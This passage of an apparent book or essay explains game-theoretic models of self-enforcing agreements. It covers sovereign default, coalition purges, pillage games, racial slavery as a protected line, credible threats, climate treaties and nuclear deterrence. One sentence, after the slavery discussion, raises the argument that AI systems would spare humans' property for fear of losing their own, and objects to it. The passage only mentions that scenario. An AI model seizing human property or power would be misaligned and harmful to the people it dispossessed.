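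Cole and Kehoe's example is Peru. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on foreign debt to 10 per cent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies, one of which he later nationalised. Peruvians began moving their wealth abroad faster. Paying less to foreigners should have reduced the government's need to take money from its own citizens, so Cole and Kehoe conclude that the citizens had lost confidence in its respect for property. Their fear was justified, since García proposed nationalising the banks and insurance companies in 1987. But he limited the debt payments and broke the oil contracts at about the same time, so investors who fled may have been reacting to his treatment of other investors. That would be a much more direct inference than the one the theory needs, in which they judged the safety of their own property by his treatment of foreign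 lenders.

### Harm through the country's own banks

Cole and Kehoe thought in 1997 that theirs was the only explanation for sovereign debt if saving was possible and sanctions were weak. Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi (2014), in *Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions*, offer another that does not require anyone to lose trust in the government. Banks hold their own government's bonds as a source of ready cash. When the government defaults, the banks lose part of their capital and lend less, and firms invest less. This happened after Russia's 1998 default, because Russian banks had invested heavily in public bonds.

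Banks invest borrowed money along with their own, so a loss of capital reduces their investment by more than the amount lost. In the model, each unit of capital supports 1/(1 − αA) units of investment, where A is the yield on a unit invested and α is the share of a bank's revenue that its creditors can seize if it doesn't pay them. A higher α makes people more willing to lend to banks.

Suppose that default would save the country 8 in payments to foreigners and cost its banks 10 in capital, after allowing for lower taxes. With A at 1.2 and α at 0.5, investment falls by 25. Each unit would have earned a surplus of 0.2, so the country loses 5, which is less than the 8 it saves, and the government defaults. With α at 0.7, investment falls by 62.5 and the country loses 12.5, so the government repays. Stronger protection for the banks' creditors makes the government's promise to repay more credible,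 because default would do more damage at home. Myerson's leader made his promises credible in a similar way, by creating a court that could depose him.

A government that can rescue its banks has less to fear from default. If it could cover half of their losses in the second case, the country would lose only 6.25 from default, less than the 8 it saves. Gennaioli and colleagues doubt that a government in default could raise the money to rescue a whole banking system. They also assume that the government cares about all its citizens. A ruler who could spend the savings on his supporters and leave everyone else with the recession would be much less deterred.

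They tested the model on data for 1980 to 2005, which included 110 default episodes. In a comparison of 46 countries, private credit fell by 2.5 per cent of GDP in the year after a default, after allowing for growth, inflation, banking crises and investors' prior expectations of default. Credit fell further where banks' creditors had stronger legal protection. It also fell further where banks held more public bonds, though that evidence was only marginally significant. Where banks held few bonds and creditors had little protection, credit may even have risen. These differences support the bank explanation, because there is no obvious reason why a general loss of trust would reduce credit more where banks held more bonds.

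Causation is harder to establish. Banking crises accompanied 74 of the 110 defaults, and 30 of those crises began before the default. Gennaioli and colleagues allow for earlier crises but do not claim to have proved that default caused the fall in credit. *Banks, Government Bonds, and Default*, a later study by Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi, uses data on more than 20,000 banks and 20 defaults between 1998 and 2012. Banks that held more public bonds lent less during a default, mostly because of bonds they had bought in earlier years. This makes it less likely that the banks had stopped lending in order to buy cheap government bonds.

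### Paying citizens but not foreigners

The harm that default does to domestic banks restrains a government only if it cannot repay those banks while defaulting on its other creditors. Suppose a government owes 60 to foreigners and 40 to its own banks. If it could repay only the banks, it would keep the 60 and do no damage at home. Philip II practised a version of this selective defection when he stopped paying his bankers but continued to pay the long-term annuities that many of his Castilian subjects held.

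Broner, Martin and Ventura show in *Sovereign Risk and Secondary Markets* how trade in existing bonds can defeat a government's plan to default only on foreigners. Suppose everyone expects the government to pay citizens and not foreigners. A bond that promises 100 is then worthless to a foreigner who keeps it, but worth 100 to a citizen. If a foreigner sold it to a citizen for 40, the citizen would make 60. Citizens competing for that profit bid the price up until it approaches 100. By the time payment is due, the foreigners have sold all their bonds to citizens for close to full value.

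The citizens would be richer as a group if they all refused to buy the foreigners' bonds, because the foreigners would then get nothing, but each citizen gains by buying at a discount. This competition hurts the government here, whereas it helped rulers break merchants' embargoes. A promise to rescue only the banks fails similarly, because everyone else would sell their bonds to the banks before the rescue.

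Trading leaves the government with a choice between paying all bondholders and paying none, but it does not punish the government. In Broner, Martin and Ventura's model, the government chooses to pay because, once its citizens own the bonds, a default would only move wealth between them in a way it does not want. The banks that Gennaioli and colleagues describe give it another reason to pay.

Broner and colleagues' result holds only if many buyers compete and the government does not interfere with the market. A government could interfere by banning its citizens from buying the bonds, restricting money leaving the country, or making citizens doubt that it will pay anyone. Citizens also need enough money to buy the bonds. Foreign lenders would have found it much harder to sell their debt to citizens in the early 1980s, when most lending to developing countries took the form of bank loans, which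 could not easily be resold.

Gennaioli and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer that found no systematic difference in how recent defaulters treated domestic and foreign creditors. Governments do discriminate by type of lender, however. *Creditors' Seniority and Sovereign Risk* (Ferrero, Kambou and Keita, 2026) describes a customary order of priority that puts the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank first, other governments next, and private lenders last. Trading the debt does not prevent this discrimination unless private bondholders can sell their claims to a lender with higher priority.

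### Estimates of the damage

Defaults usually happen in bad times, so a recession after a default may have other causes. Kuvshinov and Zimmermann (2019), in *Sovereigns going bust*, accounted for this by giving more weight to comparisons between countries that had looked similarly likely to default. They estimate that default lowers GDP by 2.7 per cent at first and by 3.7 per cent after five years, when the loss is greatest. The economy then recovers. If a systemic banking crisis follows the default, the loss reaches about 9.5 per cent, which fits the idea that default does much of its damage by harming banks.

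Kuvshinov and Zimmermann find that investment and foreign trade both collapse after a default. A country in a deep recession imports less, and exporters struggle when they cannot get credit, so trade could fall even if other countries did not retaliate.

*The aftermath of sovereign debt crises* (Esteves, Kenny and Lennard, 2026) uses historical accounts to identify defaults that did not seem to result from the state of the economy. Across 50 countries that defaulted between 1870 and 2010, it finds a loss of up to 3.2 per cent of GDP and a full recovery after five years. These figures are averages, and outcomes varied widely depending on what caused the default.

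Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Reinhart (2024) reach a much bleaker conclusion from 221 defaults between 1815 and 2020. They compare defaulters with similar countries that did not default, partly by using a weighted combination of other countries to estimate how each defaulter would have fared without defaulting. Defaulters fall 8.5 per cent behind in GDP per person within three years, and nearly 20 per cent after a decade.

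This difference can determine whether the expected loss deters default. Suppose default would save a government 20 per cent of a year's GDP. An average loss of 2.5 per cent a year for five years totals 12.5 per cent, too little to deter it. A gap that widens to 20 per cent over ten years adds up to about a year's GDP, and would deter almost any government that expected it and cared about the next decade. The smaller estimates are probably closer to the effect of default itself, because they are adjusted more carefully for whatever else had gone wrong. But the defaults that happened may be the less damaging ones, since governments that expected ruin would have tried to keep paying.

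Lost credit adds less to these totals than Eaton and Gersovitz's permanent embargo would suggest. Gennaioli and colleagues note that exclusion from international markets is usually brief and that sanctions are rare. Default can also bring less relief than creditors' headline losses imply. *The Costs of Sovereign Debt Crises*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that a restructuring may cover only part of what a country owes.

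Larger defaults tend to go with worse recessions. Gordon and Guerron-Quintana (2025), in *Sovereign Default Intensity and Noise Bargaining*, present a model in which a deep recession helps to cause a large cut in the debt. Creditors reject a large cut during a short recession because they expect a better offer once the economy recovers, and they accept one mainly when the recession drags on. The pattern therefore may not show that a worse breach brings a heavier penalty.

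A government may also reduce the damage by negotiating before it misses a payment. *Costs of Sovereign Defaults*, by Asonuma, Chamon and colleagues, finds that restructurings after a default are associated with worse growth, investment, bank credit and capital flows than restructurings that pre-empt one. Governments that acted early may have been in less trouble to begin with. But if negotiating early does reduce the damage, the prospect of harm at home deters governments from open default more than from asking creditors to accept less.

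## Allies who fear being next

A government can default on foreigners while trying to keep paying its own citizens, and a ruler can rob one group of subjects with another group's support. But those who help dispossess a weaker party risk being next, because one of them may then be the weakest party left. If they foresee this, they may protect the intended victim even if they don't care what happens to it.

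As Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin recount, the economist Gordon Tullock thought that the members of a junta, a small group that rules with no superior, would plot against one another until only one man remained. Their own model, in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), also lets some members of a regime remove others whenever they are strong enough, but the group can stop shrinking well before only one man is left.

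### Coalitions that cannot afford to shrink

Each member of the model's ruling group has a fixed amount of power. A coalition with more than half of the total can remove everyone else, and those it removes lose their power and get nothing. In the simplest version, the survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power, so members gain when the group shrinks, as long as they remain in it. Nobody can make a binding promise about what happens next.

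A coalition is *stable* if no part of it would remove the rest. A part would do so only if it held more than half of the coalition's power and were itself stable. This definition is recursive and starts from a single ruler, who is stable because there is nobody left to fear. A coalition of two is therefore unstable unless both members are equally powerful, since the stronger would remove the weaker.

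Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them hold more than half of the total power and could remove the third, but the stronger survivor would then remove the weaker one. The member with 3 therefore refuses to join either of the others, and the member with 4 refuses to join the one with 5, so no pair forms and all three stay.

If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins, the total becomes 22, so the newcomer needs more than 11 and can't act alone. One or two of the others could give it a majority, but none will help because it would then outweigh its helpers. Even against the members with 4 and 5 together, it has 10 to their 9. The original three hold 12 between them and are stable without the newcomer, so they remove it, even though it is the strongest member. They would also remove a newcomer with 11, but one with 13 would remove all of them.

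If three members have powers of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest is more powerful than the other two combined. The fear of being next does not restrain it, because it can remove them without an ally and nobody would then be left to turn on it.

These numbers also show how a member can become that strong while the others look on. Suppose the member with 5 in the original group grows slowly. When it reaches 6, the other two still hold 7 between them and could remove it, but the member with 3 would be next and refuses. The fear that protected the weaker members thus protects the growing one too, until it passes 7 and no longer needs the protection. (The model keeps each member's power fixed, so it doesn't cover members who can see the growth coming.)

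If all members have nearly equal power, the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each one more than twice the last. In a group of seven, four members could remove the other three, but three of the four would then remove the fourth. Losing a member can endanger the rest. If one of the seven dies, three of the remaining six will hold just over half the power, and they can remove the others without fearing each other. Something similar may have happened in Rome. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus dominated its politics together until Crassus died fighting the Parthians in 53 BC. Within four years the other two were at war, though they also had other reasons to quarrel.

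The French Revolution is a closer match for the case of the strongest member. The National Convention, France's ruling assembly, expelled the leaders of the Girondin faction in June 1793. Georges Danton and his allies were guillotined the following April. On 26 July 1794, Maximilien Robespierre, the best-known member of the governing committee, told the Convention that it still contained conspirators but would not name them, so any deputy could be next. Deputies who had supported earlier purges joined the others in ordering his arrest the next day, and he was guillotined the day after. Fear had united them against Robespierre, but too late to save Danton.

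### Reforms that nobody dares to begin

The same fear can prevent changes that everyone would welcome. In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Acemoglu and colleagues describe an elite that rules under an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would be better off under a constitutional monarchy. But a constitution would give the middle class enough power to bring in full democracy, which the middle class prefers most and the elite least.

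Suppose the elite gets 2 per round under absolute monarchy, 3 under a constitution and 1 under democracy, and that a constitution would last one round before democracy replaced it. Reform would give the elite 1 more in the first round and 1 less in every later round. The deterrence condition implies that the elite refuses to reform if its discount factor is at least 0.5, while a less patient elite would reform.

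Both sides would gain if the middle class could promise to stop at a constitutional monarchy, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had power. The absolute monarchy survives because the better arrangement would not last. A party that fears a chain of losses may therefore keep a bad agreement as firmly as a good one.

### Looking several moves ahead

Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (1994) generalizes this reasoning. Coalitions in his theory form freely and act in public but cannot make binding contracts. Before a coalition moves, it considers which other coalitions might react, who might react to them, and so on without limit. It judges the move by where the chain might end.

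A chain counts only if each coalition that moves prefers the final arrangement to the one it leaves. In this theory, a move is deterred if it might lead to a stable arrangement in which some member of the moving coalition is no better off than before. An arrangement is stable if every move away from it is deterred. Chwe calls the biggest collection of arrangements that pass this test together the *largest consistent set*.

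In the group with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the two weaker members would both gain by removing the strongest if nothing else followed. But the member with 4 could then remove the member with 3, and would prefer to do so. That would leave the member with 3 worse off than at the start, which deters it from helping to remove the strongest.

Farsightedness can make cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma even without repetition. *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Suzuki and Muto, 2000) finds that when players act separately, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. A player who abandons mutual cooperation can expect the other to defect as well, which leaves both worse off. A player who abandons mutual defection is left with the worst outcome, because the other now has the best one and has no reason to change. If the two can move together, only mutual cooperation is stable,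 since they can switch to it from mutual defection in a single step.

Chwe's concept assumes that others can respond to a move before the player who made it benefits. When they cannot, the ordinary analysis of the prisoner's dilemma still applies. In Hume's example, the farmer whose crop ripens first refuses to help after his own harvest is in, so his neighbour has nothing left to withdraw.

The players in this theory are also so cautious that one possible bad ending deters them, however unlikely it is, whereas a real conspirator would weigh the danger against the prize. A chain may include a step where some coalition could have done better by making a different move. The largest consistent set is therefore better evidence that an arrangement outside it will fail than that an arrangement inside it will last.

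### When the strong may simply take

*Pillage and property* (2006), by the economist James Jordan, models a world with no laws, promises or other protections of that kind. Any coalition can rob a less powerful one at no cost, and always succeeds. A coalition's power can depend on what its members own, so each theft can change who can rob whom.

In one version, wealth is the only source of power. Suppose one person owns 50 coins and two others own 25 each. The richest could rob either of the others if the third stood aside. He would then have 75 coins and could take the last 25. The third person foresees this and sides with the victim. Together they own 50 coins, which matches the richest person's power, so he can't take anything.

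Three equal owners are less safe. Two of them can rob the third and split the takings, leaving each with half of the total. Neither can then rob the other, so neither has to fear being next. The pairs in the 3, 4 and 5 example could not do this because their members could not share out power. Fear of being next may therefore not deter conspirators who can divide the spoils so that they end up equally strong.

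*Dollar voting* examines a similar game, in which any coalition with more than half the wealth can take everything. If nobody looks beyond the next theft, wealth is secure only when one person owns all of it or two people own half each. Many more divisions can last as part of a *stable set*, a group of divisions where no theft leads from one to another, but some theft leads into the group from any division outside it. Jordan shows that a stable set can also describe the divisions that farsighted people would leave alone, provided they share expectations about what would follow each theft.

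*Pillage and property* proves that every stable set contains only a finite number of divisions, so a small change in wealth will usually upset such a balance. If the owner of 50 coins finds one more, he is richer than the other two combined and can take everything they have. A good harvest or a lucky investment could have the same effect.

The fragility also makes it harder to use wealth efficiently. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) finds that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient allocation. For example, an owner may refuse to sell a field to a neighbour who could get more from it, because the sale would make the neighbour strong enough to take the rest of the owner's property. It also shows that a broader notion of stability, the legitimate set, can support all the efficient allocations for many measures of power.

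### What a would-be conspirator has to believe

The fear of being next deters a member only if the danger seems large enough. In the group with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the weakest member gets a quarter of the spoils while all three remain. If it helps the member with 4 remove the strongest, its share rises to three-sevenths for as long as the pair lasts. It stays loyal if it thinks the chance that its partner would then promptly betray it is above about 42 per cent.

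| Pair that removes the third member | Weaker partner's share before | Weaker partner's share if the pair lasts | Chance of betrayal at which it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 25% | 43% | above 42% |
| 3 and 5 | 25% | 37.5% | above 33% |
| 4 and 5 | 33% | 44% | above 25% |

Chwe's cautious players would refuse in all three cases if there were any chance of being next, but a real junta member who trusts an old comrade might well join him.

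An ally's fear of being next is also weaker when it expects the betrayal to come later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the member with 3 is better off joining the member with 4 if it expects nine or more rounds of larger shares before its partner turns on it.

Deterrence also depends on members following the reasoning. In a group of seven, a conspirator has to see that four survivors would not last, because three of them would remove the fourth, and that those three would then stop, because no two could trust each other. In a group of 15, the conspirator has to think through another round of removals. Participants in the network experiment by Gallo and colleagues seemed to have similar trouble foreseeing partial collapses. A member who gets the reasoning wrong may join a purge undeterred and become its next victim.

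The argument also requires that conspirators cannot commit to stopping after the first removal. If the member with 4 units of power could give half a unit to the member with 3, each would have 3.5 and neither could remove the other, so they could safely remove the strongest member. Conspirators have long looked for substitutes for this transfer, including hostages, marriages between their families, and shared command of the troops. Any substitute that works puts the third member in more danger, because the other two have less to fear from each other.

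A strong member could also use this kind of commitment to save itself. In the group with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest member is doomed because it would dominate any coalition that accepted it. If it could cut its power to 4.5, the members with 3 and 4 would rather rule with it than with the member who holds 5, because their shares would be larger. But they would have to believe that it had destroyed the rest of its power rather than hidden it.

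### A line between the protected and the unprotected

The agents in these models differ only in power or wealth, so removing the weakest always makes somebody else the weakest. Real groups can also be divided by nationality, religion, ancestry or legal status. If everyone agrees that only people on one side of such a line may be robbed, the robbers need not fear being next. They then have a separate, self-enforcing agreement not to rob one another, which robbing an outsider does not break.

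Slavery in colonial Virginia and later in the United States shows how long such a line can last. In 1676, servants and enslaved people fought together in Bacon's Rebellion against the colony's governor. A 1705 law ordered churchwardens to seize the horses, cattle and hogs of enslaved people, sell them, and give the proceeds to the poor of the parish. It also required masters to give white servants food, money or goods at the end of their service, and forbade them to whip a Christian white servant naked without a magistrate's order.

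The historian Edmund Morgan argues in *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975) that racial laws of this kind helped separate poor white Virginians from enslaved Black people and tie them to the planters. The poor of the parish had received a share of the seized livestock. Historians still dispute how deliberate the policy was, but poor white people had less reason to see the seizure of enslaved people's property as a threat to their own.

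The line was also easy to apply. Since 1662, Virginian law had made a child free or enslaved according to the mother's status. In 1806, the state's highest court held that people who looked white or Native American were presumed free, so anyone claiming to own them had to prove it. People who looked Black had to prove they were free. By 1860, nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States, a country that otherwise gave property strong legal protection. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Supreme Court used that protection to defend slavery. It ruled that Black people could not be citizens, and that Congress could not ban slavery in the western territories because this would deprive slaveholders of their property without due process of law.

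Free Black people had reason to fear being next, because they were of the same race as the people already enslaved. Kidnappers sold some of them into slavery. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, anyone accused of being a runaway had no right to a jury trial or to testify. The official who decided the case received ten dollars for sending the accused south and five for releasing them.

Abraham Lincoln argued that the reasons used to justify slavery also endangered white people. In a private note from around 1854, he imagined someone who claims the right to enslave others because his skin is lighter. By that rule, Lincoln warned, the first person he met with even lighter skin could enslave him. Lincoln made the same point about superior intelligence. The argument is strong against a rule based on degree, because almost everyone ranks below somebody. But American slavery relied on a category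 that the law set by descent and appearance. Slaveholders did not go on to enslave the darker or less intelligent white citizens, and it took a civil war to end slavery.

A line based on a category is safer for those inside it than one based on strength, wealth or ability. This is also the main objection to the similar argument that AI systems would spare humans' property for fear of losing their own.

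Belonging to a group protects people only while its members agree on who belongs. The Convention's purges had no fixed limit, because the revolutionaries could call almost anyone an enemy of the people, including the deputies who had condemned the previous enemies. Most populations can also be divided in several ways. A person who is safe as a citizen may be exposed as a member of a minority religion, and allies who agree on one victim may suspect each other of planning to draw the line differently next time. That suspicion can protect outsiders, but it does little for them where the line has been settled for generations and the people inside it are strong enough without them.

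## Whether the threatened chain would be carried out

Partners who punish a party for breaking an agreement usually lose something themselves. A merchant who joins an embargo loses a market, and a state that cuts off trade loses imports. If a party considering a breach doubts that its partners would accept such losses, the threat of a cascade will not deter it, however much harm a real one would do.

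Suppose a strong party can keep or break an agreement, and its partner can then carry on dealing with it or leave. If the strong party keeps the agreement, each gets 5. If it breaks the agreement and the partner carries on, the strong party gets 8 and the partner 2. If the partner leaves, the strong party gets 1 and the partner nothing. The partner announces that it will leave after any breach. A strong party that believed this would keep the agreement, and the partner would never have to act on its threat. Neither could gain by changing only its own plan, so this is an equilibrium. But after a breach, the partner would get 2 by carrying on and nothing by leaving, so it would carry on. The strong party can foresee this, so it breaks the agreement.

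The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1975 that rules out such threats. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if each player's plan is the best it can do from every point at which it might have to choose, including points the players never expect to reach. In a short game, one can find it by starting with the last choice and working backwards, as the strong party did here. If the partner could get 3 by leaving for another customer, it would leave, so the strong party would keep the agreement. The partner's outside option therefore matters as well as the strong party's.

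Zagare, in *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, separates a threat's credibility from its capability. A capable threat would, if carried out, leave its target worse off than if the target had left things alone. If the strong party could get 6 after its partner left, the threat would not be capable, and the strong party would break the agreement even if it were certain that the partner would leave. Zagare finds that deterrence always fails without a capable threat but can succeed without a credible one. In his example, a challenger decides whether to make a demand, a defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger then decides whether to fight. A challenger that would back down if resisted has no reason to make the demand, even if the defender would also rather give way than fight.

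### Leaving the punishment to others

When a punishment needs many partners, each would prefer that the others carry it out. Suppose a strong party has cheated one of its ten partners and will make amends if at least eight of them boycott it. Each partner gains 3 if the boycott succeeds, and each one that joins loses 1. If seven others have joined, a partner gains 2 by joining, but if eight others have joined, it gets 3 by staying out and only 2 by joining. Everyone would therefore like to be one of the two who stay out, and if too many wait for the rest to join, the boycott fails. In a group of hundreds, a partner can safely assume that its own choice won't determine whether the boycott succeeds.

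A group can penalise members who don't take part, as the Hansa did when it shut out Bremen, but then somebody has to bear the burden of imposing that penalty too.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 capped the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries and let them trade emission permits. Its parties could suspend the trading rights of a country that missed its cap. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett argued that in important cases they probably would not do so. Suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits and hurt the countries that needed to buy them. Suspending a large buyer would lower the price and hurt the sellers. Some countries would gain from each suspension, so the penalty could also divide the countries that had complied.

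A victim that can retaliate alone doesn't have this problem. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and WTO panels ruled against it. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, to take effect in December 2003, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before that date. Barrett treats such retaliation as harming only its target, although European shoppers would also have paid more for the fruit. The threat ended the breach but had not prevented it. Barrett thinks the long delay between a violation and the permitted response probably explains why the United States imposed the tariffs at all.

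### Forgiveness and the size of treaties

Grim trigger, the policy of withdrawing cooperation for good, passes Selten's test. Once each side expects the other to withdraw, neither can gain by cooperating alone. But both would be better off if they agreed to start again. In agreement B from the running example, the defector gains 4 by breaking the agreement and loses 9 if the boycott is permanent. If the defector expects the victim to relent after one round, it expects to lose only 0.9, so it breaks the agreement.

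Such a deal is a *renegotiation*. Roughly, an equilibrium is *renegotiation-proof* if the players would never all prefer to switch to another self-enforcing arrangement. Barrett (*International Cooperation and the International Commons*, 2000) thinks treaties should have to pass this test, because governments do renegotiate them. If they must, the folk theorem no longer guarantees that a treaty among three or more countries can sustain full cooperation, even if all of them are patient. The economic models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), including a renegotiation-proof repeated game, imply that treaties can do little when many countries share a resource.

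In *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, Barrett (1995) works through a simple case that is not a repeated game. Ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit that any country cuts is worth 10 to every country, while a country's own cost rises with the square of the amount it cuts. Countries that sign a treaty do what is best for the signatories as a group, and each of the others does what is best for itself.

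| Countries in the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

A member of a four-country treaty gets 5,600 but would get 6,200 if it left and the other three carried on, so it leaves. A member of a three-country treaty gains nothing by leaving, which makes three the largest stable size. A treaty of that size achieves only about 12 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation.

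Full cooperation would be easy to sustain if the other nine countries could commit to abandoning the treaty if one left, because the leaver's payoff would then fall from 20,000 to 3,800. But the nine would also get only 3,800 each, compared with 16,600 if they continued without the leaver. So they would continue, reducing their own cuts from 400 units each to 360. The leaver would lose 7,200 from the dirtier environment and save 19,800 in costs.

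Barrett also tried other assumptions about costs and benefits. Some allowed a treaty with many members, but only where full cooperation would achieve little more than no treaty. One departure from a large treaty harms each remaining member only slightly, so only a mild response is in their interest. When cooperation would bring large gains, deterring free riders tends to require stiff penalties, and threats to impose those are the hardest to believe. Governments may therefore settle for a treaty that everyone joins but that requires little of its members.

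The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did much better. It bans trade between members and non-members in these chemicals and in products containing them. A trade ban usually hurts both sides, but the members had a reason to want this one. As they cut their own production, factories in other countries could have expanded and sold to them, undoing part of their effort, which Barrett calls *leakage*. The ban would prevent this, so the threat was credible, and the members never had to carry it out. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the members hinted at trade restrictions and did not have to impose them.

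The members also paid developing countries' costs of complying, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to make these payments. Both had large home markets, so they probably had less to fear from a trade ban than small countries did. Barrett adds that the circumstances were unusually favourable, because the substitutes were fairly cheap and the companies making the old chemicals were well placed to sell the new ones. He doubts that a similar ban would work for climate change. Almost every product causes some emissions, so the sanctions might have to be very broad, and they could start a trade war.

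### Penance instead of exclusion

Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, are much more optimistic. They note that earlier studies found renegotiation so damaging partly because those studies used symmetrical punishments, which hurt the punisher as well as the defector. They instead use a one-sided punishment, adapted from Eric van Damme's 1989 work on two players. The defector does *penance* by performing its side of the agreement once while its next partner does nothing in return, and then everyone goes back to normal.

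Suppose that doing its part costs each party 9 per round and brings the other 10, so each gains 1 per round from the agreement. With a discount factor of 0.9, a party that skips its part saves 9. In the next round it does penance, which costs it 9, and the renewed cooperation that follows has a present value of 9. These cancel out, so from that round on the defector gains nothing overall, just as if its partner had withdrawn for good. If it refuses to do penance, its partner does nothing for it that round and demands the same penance in the next, so refusing is no better.

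The partner has no reason to excuse the defector from the penance, because resuming cooperation at once would be worth 10 to it, while receiving the penance first is worth 19. Under grim trigger, the partner would get nothing while the punishment lasted, so it would welcome an offer to ignore the breach and resume cooperation.

In a larger community where everyone sees every breach, the defector does penance for whichever partner it meets next, and the others go on cooperating among themselves. The defector risks its future cooperation with all of them, so this can sustain as much cooperation as a threat that everyone will stop cooperating forever. When people see only their own dealings, renegotiation weakens the threat because most of them don't know who owes penance. But Ali and colleagues find that the proportional loss of cooperation shrinks towards zero as the community grows.

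For a dominant party with many partners, renegotiation need not weaken the threat at all, even if each partner sees only its own dealings. Suppose a firm fails to pay one of its workers. He tells the others, and as the news spreads they stop working for it. The firm then privately offers each worker a new start. The worker can agree on condition that the firm first pays him for a time without getting any work. These terms leave the firm with no net gain and the worker with a gain, so no other terms would be better for both. This works because outsiders have to punish only the firm. In a community of equals, two members may cheat each other at the same time, and no settlement between them could leave both with nothing, because they could do better together.

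The result depends on several assumptions. Each pair must see its own dealings without error, and the workers must be able to talk to one another and have no reason to lie. The two sides must also be able to adjust how much each does for the other. The friends in the village networks could not do this, because a favour there had a fixed size. The result also shows only that such an arrangement can hold, so the parties still have to converge on it.

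A very strong principal might not accept penance. In the example, the defector accepts because refusing would leave it with nothing. Suppose it could secure 0.5 per round without its partners. Refusing for good would then be worth 5 to it. It would accept penance only if penance followed by cooperation were worth at least as much, so the penance could take away no more than 4, and the agreement would deter it only from defections that gain up to 4.5, instead of 9. Exclusion would deter it equally well, so penance makes the threat easier to believe but can't make it larger. A principal that does as well alone as with its partners would accept no penance. A strong principal may also be able to stop its partners from talking to one another.

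Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next, but nothing enforced this penalty. The next period's cap needed that country's consent, so it could insist on a generous one, or accept the cap and miss it again. Barrett concludes that the rule could not deter anyone, because each offender would have to inflict the penalty on itself. Canada, whose emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target, left the protocol in 2012.

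### Taking the decision out of anyone's hands

Nuclear strategists have faced an extreme version of the credibility problem. A government that has already suffered a nuclear attack may gain nothing by destroying the attacker's cities, and may provoke a second attack. Zagare complains that classical deterrence theory can explain the long peace of the Cold War only by assuming that governments are rational when others deter them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction.

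One way to make a threat credible is to remove the option of not carrying it out. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives an example in which two states in a crisis each decide whether to escalate. If both escalate, each gets −5. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0. When they choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which each escalates with a probability of 20 per cent and has an expected payoff of −0.2. But if one state first destroys its own ability to hold back, and the other sees this, the other must choose between −1 for holding back and −5 for escalating. It therefore holds back, and the first state gets 1.

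In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer connected to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. If anyone attacked the United States, it would go off automatically and nobody could stop it. According to Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014), Kahn invented it to dramatise what he disliked in the orthodox view that any nuclear war would be instant, total and unstoppable. A Hudson Institute paper lists the six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. The machine is certainly frightening and inexorable, but in a passage reproduced in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*, Kahn rejected it because a failure would kill too many people and leave no chance for anyone to intervene.

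Governments have used milder versions. During the Cold War, the Red Army was much stronger than the NATO forces facing it, and many Europeans doubted that the United States would risk a nuclear war for them. The American troops in Europe could not have won a land war, but a Soviet invasion would have had to kill tens of thousands of them, and after that an American president could hardly have stayed out. Slantchev also describes delegation, in which a government hands the decision to someone with less reason to back down. Some strategists proposed giving West Germany direct control of NATO nuclear weapons because it would have been more willing to use them against an invader.

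With clauses that take effect automatically, such as cross-default, somebody has to act to stop the penalty rather than to impose it. This helps against free-riding and delay, but the parties can still renegotiate and waive the clause, as lenders often do.

Physical and economic consequences are harder to waive. When a government defaults on bonds that its own banks hold, the banks lose capital whether or not anyone wants to punish the government. Nuclear war might harm an attacker in a similar way. Since 1983, climate scientists have argued that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests across much of the world. The attacker's people could then starve even if nobody fired back, and there would be no punisher to bribe or persuade. But researchers disagree about how much smoke would rise high enough to matter, and an attacker who doubted the effect would have no reason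 to fear it. The harm would also fall on countries that had no part in the war, and an attack that started too few fires would not cause it.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A threatener can also make a threat believable by threatening only a risk of disaster. Schelling (1980) devotes a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to this idea, titled "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". The History News Network illustrates it with two people at the edge of a cliff, where neither could fall without taking the other along and one will win a prize if the other gives in. Neither would believe a threat to jump, but one of them can start dancing closer and closer to the edge.

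Suppose the defector gains 4 from a breach and the victim loses 10, and each would lose 100 in a war. The victim would not start a war over a loss of 10. It might take steps that carry a 5 per cent risk of war, though, because its expected loss from them is only 5 and they could get the breach reversed. The defector also faces an expected loss of 5, more than it gained, so it backs down. Any risk between 4 and 10 per cent would have the same effect.

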